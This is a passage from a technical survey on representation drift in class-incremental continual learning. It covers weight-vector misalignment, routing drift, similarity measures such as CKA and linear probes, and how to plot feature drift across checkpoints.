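A class's weight vector can be wrong in length as well as direction. According to *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), the new classes' weight vectors fit the current data while the old ones get only limited updates, so the two groups can end up on different scales. A common correction, *weight alignment*, multiplies every new weight vector by the ratio of the old vectors' average length to the new vectors' average length. If only a few classes arrive at once, one unusual vector can distort that ratio, so the paper recommends applying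 only part of the correction. Rescaling doesn't change a vector's direction, so it helps only with the bias that comes from length.

### Tracking weight vectors over thirty tasks

These experiments show that a gap opens between weight vectors and class means, but they reveal little about how it grows over a long sequence. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) tracked this gap over 30 tasks in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning*. Each task uses all ten MNIST digits with the pixels shuffled in a new fixed order, and each has its own head, so the setting is task-incremental. The network has three hidden layers of 2,000 units.

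They trained in three ways. In *independent training*, a network learns each task in isolation, which shows the geometry that a task reaches without interference. In *joint training*, one network learns all the tasks at once. In *continual training*, one network learns them in order, and Li and colleagues compared four methods for doing so:

- plain training, with no protection against forgetting;
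- an L2 penalty, which pulls all the weights towards zero;
- continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting the least useful parameters to fresh random values;
- EWC, which anchors the weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

Their measure of displacement comes from the third property of neural collapse. For $K$ classes, it is

$$\text{NC}_3 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(1-\cos(\tilde w_k, \tilde\mu_k)\bigr),$$

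where $\tilde w_k$ and $\tilde\mu_k$ are the weight vector and the class mean after subtracting the average over all classes. It is 0 when every weight vector points along its class mean and 1 when they are at right angles.

NC₃ rose under all four methods. It rose fastest with plain training, approaching the level of joint training. With EWC it rose more slowly but never levelled off. With the L2 penalty and continual backpropagation, it levelled off after the first few tasks, far below the joint-training level.

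Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely the head can turn. In plain training the head follows only the new classes, and EWC holds it in an orientation that no longer matches the features, whereas the L2 penalty and continual backpropagation leave it free to follow the class means. This explanation suits a shared head better than it suits their experiment, in which each task has its own head and training on a later task sends no gradient to the earlier ones. An L2 penalty shrinks the earlier heads' weight vectors but doesn't turn them. The plateaus therefore probably occur because the features stay better organised, not because the old weight vectors track them.

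Joint training had the highest NC₃, even though it uses data from every task throughout and so has no earlier tasks to forget. Alignment apparently gets worse when a single network has to handle thirty pixel orders. So a high value doesn't by itself mean that a weight vector has fallen behind its class, and the rise in NC₃ over the sequence may partly reflect the growing number of tasks that share the network.

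#### Spread, angles and lengths

EWC kept the most accuracy on early tasks, but its within-class spread rose quickly and passed even the joint-training level. Li and colleagues measured this spread as the average squared distance of features from their class mean, divided by the average squared length of the centred class means. Under the other three methods, this ratio stayed near the level of independent training, with larger swings for plain training.

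Li and colleagues conclude that EWC restricts the weights so tightly that features of later classes can't gather around their means. But the ratio would also rise if the class means moved closer together, so a higher ratio doesn't show that the clusters grew. Either change makes a single vector a worse representation of the class, even if the vector is exactly at the mean.

They also measured the angles between class means separately from the lengths of the means. For angles, they averaged the difference between each pair's cosine and the ideal $-1/(K-1)$. For lengths, they averaged the difference between each mean's length and the average length. The angles changed only slightly over the sequence, while the lengths changed a lot and differently for each method.

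The contrast comes partly from how the measures are defined. Doubling every feature vector doubles the length measure and leaves the angle measure unchanged, so a change of scale alone would look like lost balance. The stable angles are still informative, because they can occur even when weight vectors no longer point at their classes. If all the class means of a task rotated together, the angles between them would stay the same, but weight vectors that didn't rotate with them would be misaligned.

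#### The check on photographs

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 30 five-class tasks from Tiny-ImageNet. They replaced EWC with a form of distillation, the technique behind LwF. NC₃ again rose steadily with plain training. It stayed close to the level of independent training with the L2 penalty and continual backpropagation, and distillation also kept it low. Within-class spread under distillation jumped at the second task and then settled.

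The paper's abstract describes the separation of weights and class means as universal, but the second experiment suggests that training can largely avoid it. The growing spread under EWC was observed only on shuffled digits, since the second experiment did not include EWC. In both experiments the network was told which task each image came from, so the results don't show how often a displaced weight vector would cause an image to be misclassified as a class from another task.

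### Fixed targets

With fixed targets, displacement occurs when training fails to bring the features of a class to its target.

*Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse* (2025) describes a method of this kind, ProNC, in which the targets are not strictly fixed. After the first task, ProNC computes a set of equally spaced targets that lie close to the class means the network has learned. Randomly placed targets might not fit those features. Before each later task it adds targets for the new classes and keeps the underlying axes unchanged, so that the old targets turn as little as possible. The loss combines cross-entropy with two further terms. Larue's account of the training gives them, for an image with normalised features $z$, as

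$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\langle z, u_y\rangle - 1\bigr)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\langle z, z^-\rangle - 1\bigr)^2.$$

One loss term pulls the features towards the target $u_y$ of the correct class. Another, a distillation term, holds them near $z^-$, the features that the previous network computed for the same image.

Even a small movement of the targets can matter if the old data are no longer available for refitting the features to the moved targets. *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry* (2026) combined growing targets with a frozen feature extractor and a head fitted by ridge regression one task at a time. Equally spaced targets (an equiangular tight frame, or ETF) were equivalent to ordinary ones, which give each class its own coordinate. Adding targets as the classes arrived made the results worse, because the old classes' part of the fit was out of date.

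#### Routing drift

Larue (2026), in *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, studied failures in networks trained with ProNC and a replay buffer. The classifier chooses the target with the highest cosine similarity to an image's features. All targets have the same length and spacing, so the head is not biased toward any class. The features of an image from an old class can still have the highest cosine similarity to a target from another task.

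Larue calls this failure *routing drift*. Suppose an image's correct class has a cosine of 0.30, the other classes of the same task have at most 0.25, and a class from a later task has 0.34. The image counts as correct in a task-incremental test but as an error in a class-incremental test.

To separate the two parts of the decision, let $R$ be the event that the predicted class belongs to the right task, and $Q$ the event that the correct class scores highest among the classes of its own task. The prediction is correct only when both happen, so

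$$\text{class-incremental accuracy} = P(R)\cdot P(Q \mid R).$$

$P(R)$ is the *route accuracy*. Larue takes the route from the classifier's ordinary choice of class, so no separate part of the network predicts the task.

On CIFAR-100, with ten tasks and 200 stored images, the final network had a task-incremental accuracy of 85.5%, but it assigned only 42.8% of test images to the right task (its route accuracy), and its class-incremental accuracy was 41.7%. Once it had the right task, it picked the correct class about 97% of the time (41.7/42.8), so 98% of its errors came from assigning an image to the wrong task.

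That last figure is less remarkable than it seems, because 90 of the 99 wrong classes belong to other tasks, so errors spread at random would land there 91% of the time. The images assigned to the wrong task provide stronger evidence. By the same figures, the correct class still had the highest score within its own task for about 77% of them, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. The features had kept much of what distinguishes a class from the others in its task, but the comparison across tasks had failed.

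This was not visible in the stored images, which the network routed almost perfectly at the end of training. The 200 stored images amounted to two per class, and the network had trained on them repeatedly, so they stayed close to their targets while the other images of their classes spread out. When Larue used the stored images to fit a correction for each task's scores, route accuracy on test images fell from 42.8% to 30.7%.

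#### Why the features miss their targets

Larue attributes the unequal spread to unequal training. The network trains on all the images of each new class, but on old classes only through a few stored images and the distillation term. The loss weights may add to this. On CIFAR-100, the distillation term had a weight of 170 and the term that pulls features to their targets had a weight of 18, so training put far more pressure on keeping features where they were than on moving them to their targets. More generally, *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* argues that protecting old classes leaves new ones undertrained, so their features may never gather tightly around one point.

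The resulting displacement looks large. In the CIFAR-100 test, the average cosine between a target and the estimated position of its class was about 0.2, an angle of about 79 degrees. Some of this displacement may be harmless, since a component shared by all images and perpendicular to every target would lower all the cosines without changing which class is predicted. The estimates of the old classes' positions are also uncertain.

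#### Correcting the route

Larue's correction leaves the trained network as it is and changes only how it scores classes:

1. It estimates a linear map from the previous network's features to the current ones, using the images available at the end of the task, and applies it to the stored position of each old class.
2. It measures the typical distance of each class's stored images from that position, and uses this as the radius of the class after shrinking the differences between classes.
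3. It pulls each position slightly back towards the class's target.
4. It scores each class by the distance from the image's features to that position, divided by the radius.
5. It puts this score and the original cosine score on a common scale and adds them, with a weight of $q/(q+1)$ on the new score, where $q$ is the number of classes per task.

If the features had collapsed perfectly onto their targets, with equal radii, the two scores would rank the classes identically and the correction would change nothing. The table compares the same trained networks with and without the correction, averaged over three runs.

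| Dataset | Stored images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Route accuracy before | Route accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 66.1% | 70.4% | 66.6% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 72.2% | 73.7% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 41.7% | 49.7% | 42.8% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 48.7% | 53.3% | 50.1% | 55.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 25.8% | 31.4% | 28.6% | 34.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 500 | 26.6% | 32.2% | 29.4% | 35.5% |

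The gains were largest where task-incremental accuracy exceeded route accuracy by the most, as the explanation predicts. On CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images, task-incremental accuracy rose by only 1.8 points, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right task more often.

With ten classes per task, the new score gets 91% of the weight, so the corrected classifier mostly compares images with the estimated class positions, much as a nearest-class-mean classifier does. Larue presents the method as preserving the fixed targets, but they contribute less. On CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images, the new score alone reached 46.2%, and adding the cosine score raised this to 49.2%, even without the pull in step 3. These gains depended on moving the class positions, since accuracy stayed at 41.7% when Larue left each position at its target.

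The correction also leaves much of the problem unsolved, since nearly half of the CIFAR-100 test images still went to the wrong task.

### What would count as a repair

The three kinds of prototype call for different repairs, and an improvement in one measure can be misleading for another. A repair to a stored mean succeeds to the extent that it brings the mean to the oracle mean. A system that keeps images can recompute the mean, as Rebuffi and colleagues did, but a system without them has to estimate how the mean has moved from the new data.

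Turning a weight vector towards the current class mean and giving it the same length as the others would restore the geometry of neural collapse. But joint training had the highest NC₃ in Li and colleagues' experiments, so a smaller angle alone doesn't prove that the classifier has improved. A better test is to compare the accuracy of the head with that of oracle means on the same features, as Łapacz and colleagues did for the stability gap. The difference is roughly the accuracy that a better head could recover. It was almost 23 points in the first row of Rebuffi and colleagues' table.

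Displacement is harder to repair by moving the prototype when the prototype is a fixed target, because moving one target towards its class spoils the equal spacing that makes the scores comparable. Either training has to bring the old features back, which requires old images or a good substitute, or the classifier has to account for where the features actually are. Any such repair needs to be tested on images the network has not trained on, because Larue's stored images looked almost perfectly placed while most of the test images were assigned to the wrong task.

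All of these repairs represent each class with a single vector. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* instead uses a structure of several connected points for each class, to follow features that don't gather in one place. But once the features of an old class overlap with those of a new one, no change to the prototypes can separate them, and the feature extractor has to change.

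## How is the movement measured?

The choice of measure partly determines whether a prototype seems to need repair and whether a repair seems to have worked. For almost all measures, the researcher passes a fixed set of old-class images, the *probe set*, through the network at two points in training and compares the two sets of features. An exemplar-free system has no old images, so it can't make this comparison itself, and the experimenter has to do it.

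Let $X$ be the matrix of earlier features and $Y$ the matrix of later ones, with a row for each of the $n$ images and a column for each of the $d$ features.

One small example runs through the whole comparison. A network has two features and two old classes, tightly clustered around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each class's weight vector points at its mean. Training on a new task then does one of three things:

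- (a) It rotates all the features by 90 degrees, so the means move to (0, 1) and (0, −1).
- (b) It doubles all the features, so the means move to (2, 0) and (−2, 0).
- (c) It shifts the second class onto the first, so both means are at (1, 0).

If the head stays the same, (b) does not reduce accuracy on the two classes, while (a) and (c) both cut it to 50%, which is chance. A new head could fully restore accuracy in (a) but could not raise it above chance in (c).

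### Distances

The simplest measure is how far a single image's features move between two points in training, $\|f_t(x)-f_{t-1}(x)\|$. It needs old images but no labels. The two points can be successive iterations, epochs or tasks, and the choice affects the result. If an image's features go from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back during one task, the two steps add up to 2.83, but the displacement over the whole task is 0. Measuring at every iteration reveals jumps like the one Caccia and colleagues found at task boundaries, while measuring once per task shows only the net displacement over the task.

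In the example, the average movement is 1.41 in (a) and 1 in both (b) and (c), although (b) is harmless and (c) destroys the distinction between the classes. In (c), the first class stays still and the second moves by 2. Using the largest movement instead gives 2 for (c), but a single unusual image can then determine the result. Scaling all feature vectors to length one first, as Caccia and colleagues did, reduces the movement in (b) to zero. It also hides changes in length, which can matter to a classifier that uses distances.

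Computing the displacement of a class mean, $\delta_c^t$, requires labels. It gives the same values here because the classes are tight. In a looser class, it misses movements of individual samples that cancel out.

The distance from a prototype to the oracle mean, $\|m_c-\mu_c^t\|$, equals the displacement of the class mean only if nobody has corrected the prototype. Otherwise it measures the error that the correction left. In their analysis, Xu and Krawczyk scale this error by the spread of the class:

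$$\sqrt{(m_c-\mu_c^t)^\top(\Sigma_c^t)^{-1}(m_c-\mu_c^t)},$$

where $\Sigma_c^t$ is the covariance of the class's current features. A gap of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where the class has a standard deviation of 0.1, and as 0.5 where it has a standard deviation of 2. Neither version takes account of where the other classes are. In (b), both stored means are wrong by 1, yet a nearest-class-mean classifier still gets every image right.

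### Directions

The cosine between an image's old and new features is

$$\frac{\langle f_t(x),\,f_{t-1}(x)\rangle}{\|f_t(x)\|\,\|f_{t-1}(x)\|}.$$

Neuroscientists similarly compare recordings of the same neurons on different days. They call the list of activities a *population vector* and often use the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each vector's average before taking the cosine, so raising every feature by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. The example uses the cosine because, with only two features, a Pearson correlation can only be 1 or −1.

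The cosine is 0 for every image in (a) and 1 for every image in (b). In (c) it is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so the average is 0, the same as in (a). The average cosine is correctly unaffected by the doubling, but it can't distinguish a repairable change from an irreparable one.

### Relative positions

All these measures compare an image with its own earlier features. But a new head can separate the classes as long as they remain apart from each other, wherever they are. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, therefore compared pairs of images instead. After subtracting each feature's average over the probe set, the matrix $XX^\top$ holds the dot product between every pair of images. *Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is the cosine between the old and new versions of this matrix, treated as two long vectors:

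$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating all the features or multiplying them by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, so CKA is 1 in (a) and (b). If the classes in (c) were single points, all the new features would coincide and CKA would be 0/0. If instead each class has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, CKA falls to 0.01.

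*Procrustes distance* starts from the features themselves. It finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings the new features closest to the old ones and reports the remaining gap, $\min_Q\|X-YQ\|_F$. Per image, this is 0 in (a) but 1 in both (b) and (c), because a rotation can't undo the doubling. The angular version also removes the overall scale. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) relates it to the score

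$$\text{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\|XX^\top\|_*\,\|YY^\top\|_*}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The angular distance is the arccosine of this score: 0 degrees in (a) and (b), and 82 degrees in (c).

CKA and the angular distance identify (c) as the damaging change. But they show no change in (a), where the old head fails completely, because they measure the arrangement of the features and not the head.

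### What a linear map can recover

The next measure allows any linear map, not just a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues define the share of the variation in $X$ that the best map from $Y$ explains:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\min_B\|X-YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

The score is 1 in (a) and (b) and 0.02 in (c). A map in the other direction, from the old features to the new ones, would score about 0.5 in (c), because it could still predict some of the scatter within the merged classes. Methods that update stored means usually fit their maps in this direction, so a small error in the fit doesn't show that the old classes are still distinct.

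The linear map also needs to be fitted on more images than the network has features. Otherwise, it can usually reproduce the old features perfectly, whatever happened during training. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that every measure unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same result for all representations with at least as many features as images.

A *linear probe* measures only how well a linear classifier can separate the old classes. The researcher freezes the network, trains a new linear classifier on its features for the old classes, and measures the classifier's accuracy. The fall in this accuracy between two points in training is often called representation forgetting. The probe needs separate labelled old images for training and testing, because a classifier with more features than images can fit almost any labels. Its accuracy is 100% in (a) and (b) and 50%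 in (c). The probe does not detect movement that leaves the classes separable, or show whether the current head can use the class information still in the features.

### The angle between a weight vector and its class

The remaining measure is the angle between a class's weight vector in the head and its current mean, both taken relative to the average over classes. The angle is 90 degrees in (a), 0 in (b), and undefined in (c), because both means there equal their average. When two means have nearly merged, small errors in estimating them can change the angle a lot.

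The angle also doesn't change when one weight vector grows longer, though the head may then favour that class. Li and colleagues account for this effect with a companion measure, the share of test images for which the head and a nearest-class-mean classifier using the current means predict different classes.

The table collects the results. Figures for (c) use the standard deviation of 0.1 wherever the scatter matters.

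| Measure | (a) Rotation | (b) Doubling | (c) Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average movement of an image | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Movement of the two class means | 1.41 and 1.41 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Average cosine of old and new features | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Procrustes distance per image | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Angular Procrustes distance | 0° | 0° | 82° |
| $R^2$ of the best linear map, new to old | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
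| Linear-probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Angle between weight vector and class mean | 90° | 0° | undefined |
| Accuracy of the old head | 50% | 100% | 50% |

### How far to trust CKA

CKA became the standard measure for comparing networks, partly because it could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting weights. But Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that common measures often disagree even on whether such networks learn similar features.

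#### Harmless changes can lower it

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the points stay put and the rest move together in one direction. If a share $\rho$ of the points, the set $S$, stays, then as the others move further away CKA approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}[\|x\|^2]}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},$$

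where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the original features along their principal components. For ten equally large classes in perfect neural collapse, moving one class very far from the others takes CKA down to 1/3. The class has only become easier to tell apart.

Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a network trained on CIFAR-10 by moving whole classes in directions that left a linear classifier's boundaries intact. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell to nearly 0, although the same classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. Moving just one image out of 10,000 far enough also cut CKA sharply. They note that such shifts need not occur in many applications. In continual learning, however, training on new classes can easily push one group of classes away from another, so a fall in CKA is weak evidence of damage.

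They also retrained a network to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its layers, including one that looked like a Christmas tree, while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original 85.9%.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features is enough to make CKA approach zero between networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network has one copy of feature A and ten copies of an unrelated feature B, and another has ten copies of A and one of B. Both contain the same information, but if A and B have equal variance, CKA between the networks is about 0.2.

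#### It can stay high when information disappears

A harmful change can also have almost no effect on CKA. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* shows that a principal component's effect on CKA grows with the square of its variance, while its effect on NBS grows in proportion to the variance. Suppose the features have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and training removes the variance in the second. Two classes that differed only in the second direction can no longer be told apart, but CKA falls only from 1 to 0.99995. The angular Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 5.7 degrees.

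CKA can miss large differences in real networks too. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) found that, in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CKA detected the removal of principal components only after about 99% of them were gone. The threshold for detection was the difference between networks with different random starting weights. Davari and colleagues also found high CKA among the early layers of a normally trained network, one trained on random labels and one not trained at all, although their features looked very different.

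#### Small probe sets inflate it

The plain CKA formula gives positive scores even to unrelated features. If two networks each have $d$ independent features of equal variance, CKA on $n$ images is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 512 features, that is about 0.51 for 500 images and 0.05 for 10,000. A probe set for a few old classes can easily be as small as 500 images. The usual correction leaves each image's dot product with itself out of the calculation, and the corrected score can be negative (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024). When comparing different models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilised at about 10,000 ImageNet images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. Large probe sets use a lot of memory, so *Do Wide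 and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) computes CKA in small batches.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct for the scores that chance alone can produce. They shuffle the rows of $Y$ many times so that the images no longer match, and compute the score each time. Any real score no higher than most of the shuffled ones becomes 0, and they rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. If the researcher picks the best score over many pairs of layers, they apply the same selection to the shuffled data, because the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence between large models disappeared under global measures such as CKA, but agreement about which images are close neighbours remained.

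Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, address the opposite error, which occurs when researchers record only some of the neurons. The usual correction for few images then underestimates CKA, by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bigl(1+\frac{\gamma_a-1}{Q_a}\bigr)\bigl(1+\frac{\gamma_b-1}{Q_b}\bigr)}},$$

where $Q$ is the number of recorded neurons and $\gamma$ the effective number of dimensions in each population. With 100 of both, the estimate is about half the true value. This matters greatly for brain recordings, but a researcher who records every feature in a layer has nothing to correct.

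These corrections should matter less when comparing two stages of the same network, since its width doesn't change and the probe set can stay the same. Even an unbiased CKA would still fall if a class moved away harmlessly, and would barely change if the network lost a low-variance feature.

### Representation discrepancy

Linear probes answer a more useful question than CKA, but they are hard to analyse mathematically because the best classifier has no simple formula. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, propose a substitute. Let $h_t^k(x)$ be the output of layer $k$ after task $t$, and $X_t$ the images of task $t$. After $\Delta t$ more tasks, the *representation discrepancy* is

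$$D_t^k(\Delta t)=\min_T\,\max_{x\in X_t}\bigl\|h_t^k(x)-T\,h_{t+\Delta t}^k(x)\bigr\|,$$

the error on the worst image after the best linear map $T$ from the new features to the old. In the example it is 0 in (a) and (b) and about 1 in (c).

If the discrepancy is small, any linear classifier $C$ that worked on the old features has a near-equivalent on the new ones, namely $T$ followed by $C$, so a probe can recover almost all of the old accuracy. But a large discrepancy doesn't prove forgetting, because $T$ has to reproduce everything about the old features, including parts that don't help to separate the classes.

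#### Why it can be analysed

In a network of plain layers, the output of layer $k$ is a weight matrix times the (rectified) output of the layer below. The map $T$ can therefore be multiplied into the new weight matrix $W'$ and compared directly with the old matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the largest movement of any image's features in the layer below, and $b$ the length of the longest feature vector there. Then

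$$D_t^k\le\min_T\bigl(a\,\|TW'\|+b\,\|TW'-W\|\bigr).$$

The first term is the error passed up from the layer below, and the second is the mismatch between the weights. Kim and colleagues assume that some $T$ turns $W'$ exactly into $W$, which is always possible if $W'$ is square and invertible. $TW'$ can then be any multiple of $W$. Choosing the multiple $1/(1+\omega^2)$, with $\omega=a/b$, leads to

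$$D_t^k\le\mu_t\,c_t\,\|\mathcal{R}_t^k\|\,\frac{\omega^2+\omega}{\omega^2+1}.$$

Here $\|\mathcal{R}_t^k\|$ is the length of the longest feature vector in layer $k$ after task $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $c_t$ are constants of that network, both at least 1.

The fraction is 0.11 when $\omega$ is 0.1 and reaches 1 when $\omega$ is 1. It peaks at 1.21 when $\omega$ is about 2.4, then falls back towards 1. The paper gives a peak of about 1.35, which doesn't match its own formula. Kim and colleagues assume that $\omega$ grows in proportion to the number of later tasks, so the bound rises in a "forgetting phase" and then levels off in a "saturation phase". An earlier proof supports only the claim that the movement grows no faster than this.

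The levelling-off is less informative than it seems. Setting $T=0$ leaves an error equal to the old features, so the discrepancy cannot exceed $\|\mathcal{R}_t^k\|$. The bound settles at that level or higher because $\mu_t$ and $c_t$ are at least 1. The bound is therefore informative mainly while the features have moved little.

#### Depth and width

The final level of the bound is proportional to $\|\mathcal{R}_t^k\|$, so layers with longer features can lose more. The speed of saturation is one over the number of later tasks needed to reach the peak, and Kim and colleagues show that it is at most

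$$\frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\gamma}{\lambda_t\,m^{\beta}}\,\bigl(q+q^2+\dots+q^k\bigr),\qquad q=\lambda_t\,\mu_t\,c_t.$$

Here $m$ is the network's width, and $\lambda_t$ is the largest ratio between the size of a layer's weights after any task and after task $t$. The positive constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from an assumption that one task changes the weights by a smaller proportion in wider networks. The sum has more terms for deeper layers, and the whole expression shrinks as width grows. This suggests that deeper layers saturate sooner and wider networks later, but it doesn't prove either claim because the expression is only an upper bound on the speed.

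#### The tests

Kim and colleagues trained a nine-block ResNet on 50 tasks in a row, using two classes per task from CIFAR-100 and five per task from a small-image version of ImageNet. They trained linear probes on each block's features to measure how much the network had forgotten about the first task.

On both datasets, forgetting in the last block rose over roughly the first ten later tasks and then stayed within a band. By the end of training, forgetting was greater in deeper blocks. Across the nine blocks, it increased almost linearly with the length of the longest feature, which itself grew steadily with depth. On CIFAR-100, forgetting plateaued sooner in deeper blocks and later in networks with more channels. The exact timing of each plateau is uncertain because it was taken as the first peak of a polynomial fitted to the forgetting curve.

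Measured by the discrepancy, the features after task 1 were much closer in every block to those of the final network than to those of an untrained one, so the plateau did not mean total forgetting.

The discrepancy tracked the drop in probe accuracy well, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.74 on ImageNet. However, many quantities grow with depth, so a correlation across nine blocks doesn't show that feature length causes forgetting. Width is also a problem, because each block's output has at least 8,192 numbers and the first CIFAR-100 task has only 1,000 training images. If $T$ acted on the full output, it could usually fit all those images exactly, and the true discrepancy would be zero. The reported values would then depend partly on how far the search for $T$ had progressed.

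### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Old data needed |
|---|---|---|
| When do the features move, and how suddenly? | Movement of single images, at every iteration | A few images |
| Is a stored mean still accurate? | Distance to the oracle mean, relative to the class's spread | Labelled images |
| Have the old classes moved relative to one another? | Angular Procrustes distance, with corrected CKA as a check | Ideally thousands of images |
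| Can the old features still be rebuilt from the new ones? | $R^2$ from new to old, or representation discrepancy | Many more images than features |
| Could a new head still separate the old classes? | Linear probe | Labelled images, with some held out for testing |
| Does the head still point at the old classes? | Angle between weight vector and class mean | Labelled images |

Comparing a linear probe with the current head is the most useful way to locate damage. If the probe is at 100% and the head is at 50%, as in (a), retraining the head would be enough. If both are at 50%, as in (c), the features have to change. Measuring the movement as well shows when the damage happened.

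## How is drift drawn over the course of training, and what can the pictures show?

A measure such as CKA summarizes the movement of thousands of feature vectors in one number. A picture can show which classes moved and where they went relative to the new classes. But the features have several hundred dimensions and a picture has two, so what it shows depends heavily on how the researcher projects the features down to two dimensions.

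### Making the picture

1. **Choose a probe set.** Take equally many held-out images from each old class and keep the same images throughout. Replayed images are a poor choice because the network has trained on them repeatedly. Caccia and colleagues matched each buffered image with the most similar held-out image of its class. Under plain replay the two were less alike than under ER-ACE, especially for older tasks.
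2. **Save checkpoints.** Save one just before the new task begins, then after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 updates, and less often after that. With only one checkpoint per task, the jump at the boundary disappears.
3. **Collect the features.** Pass the probe set through every checkpoint without random alterations and record the output of the same layer each time. Also save the stored means and the head's weight vectors. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, rescales activations using running averages from recent training images, so the features can shift even if no weight changes. To avoid this, Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, used a version that normalises each image separately.
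4. **Fit one projection.** Stack the features from all checkpoints in one table (500 images and 10 checkpoints give 5,000 rows), fit the projection once to the whole table, and only then separate the points by checkpoint.
5. **Draw.** Use the same axes in every panel, colour the images by class, and give class means, stored means and weight vectors different symbols. Arrows between a class's successive means show its drift. A line from the stored mean to the current mean shows the displacement.

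### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two perpendicular directions in which the stacked features vary most. If $m$ is the average of all the rows and the two columns of $P$ are those directions, each with length one, then features $z$ appear at

$$u = P^\top(z-m).$$

PCA can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so points far apart in the picture are at least that far apart in the full space. It also puts a class mean at the average of the class's projected points, so a researcher can add prototypes and arrows after fitting.

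A PCA plot can leave out much of the variance. In perfect neural collapse, the means of $K$ classes spread equally over $K-1$ dimensions, so two axes capture 22% of the variance for 10 classes and 2% for 100. PCA therefore works best with two or three classes at a time.

t-SNE and UMAP instead try to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Yang and Dong (2024), in *Neural Surveillance*, give UMAP's measure of how similar point $j$ is to point $i$ as

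$$p_{j|i}=\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ adjusts for how crowded the region is. UMAP calculates this only for a fixed number of nearest neighbours. It then arranges the points on the plane so that similar ones lie close together and the others lie apart.

The gap in a UMAP plot between a class's old and new positions doesn't show how far the class drifted. Suppose the images of an old class lie about 0.1 apart and the whole class moves by 1. Each image's 15 nearest neighbours then all come from its own checkpoint, so UMAP has no link between the old and new positions. If the class had moved by 10, the links would be the same, so the gap could be too. Well-trained classes form tight clusters, so even a small movement can split one into two clusters in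 the plot.

Cluster sizes are unreliable for a similar reason. Doubling all the distances inside a cluster doubles $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$, which leaves the similarities unchanged. t-SNE also adjusts distances to each point's surroundings, so the same warnings apply to it.

| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it preserves | The directions of greatest variation | Each point's near neighbours | Each point's near neighbours |
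| Gap between two clusters | At most the true distance | Not a measure of distance | Not a measure of distance |
| Adding points after the fit | Exact | Not possible in the standard version | Approximate |
| Refitting the same data | Same picture, possibly mirrored | Layout can change with the random start | Layout can change with the random start |

### Why every checkpoint needs the same projection

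Fitting a new projection to each checkpoint can show movement that never happened. Suppose a network has three features and four old classes, with these means before and after a new task:

| Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| B | (−3, 0, 0) | (−3, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |
| D | (0, −2, 0) | (0, 0, −4) |

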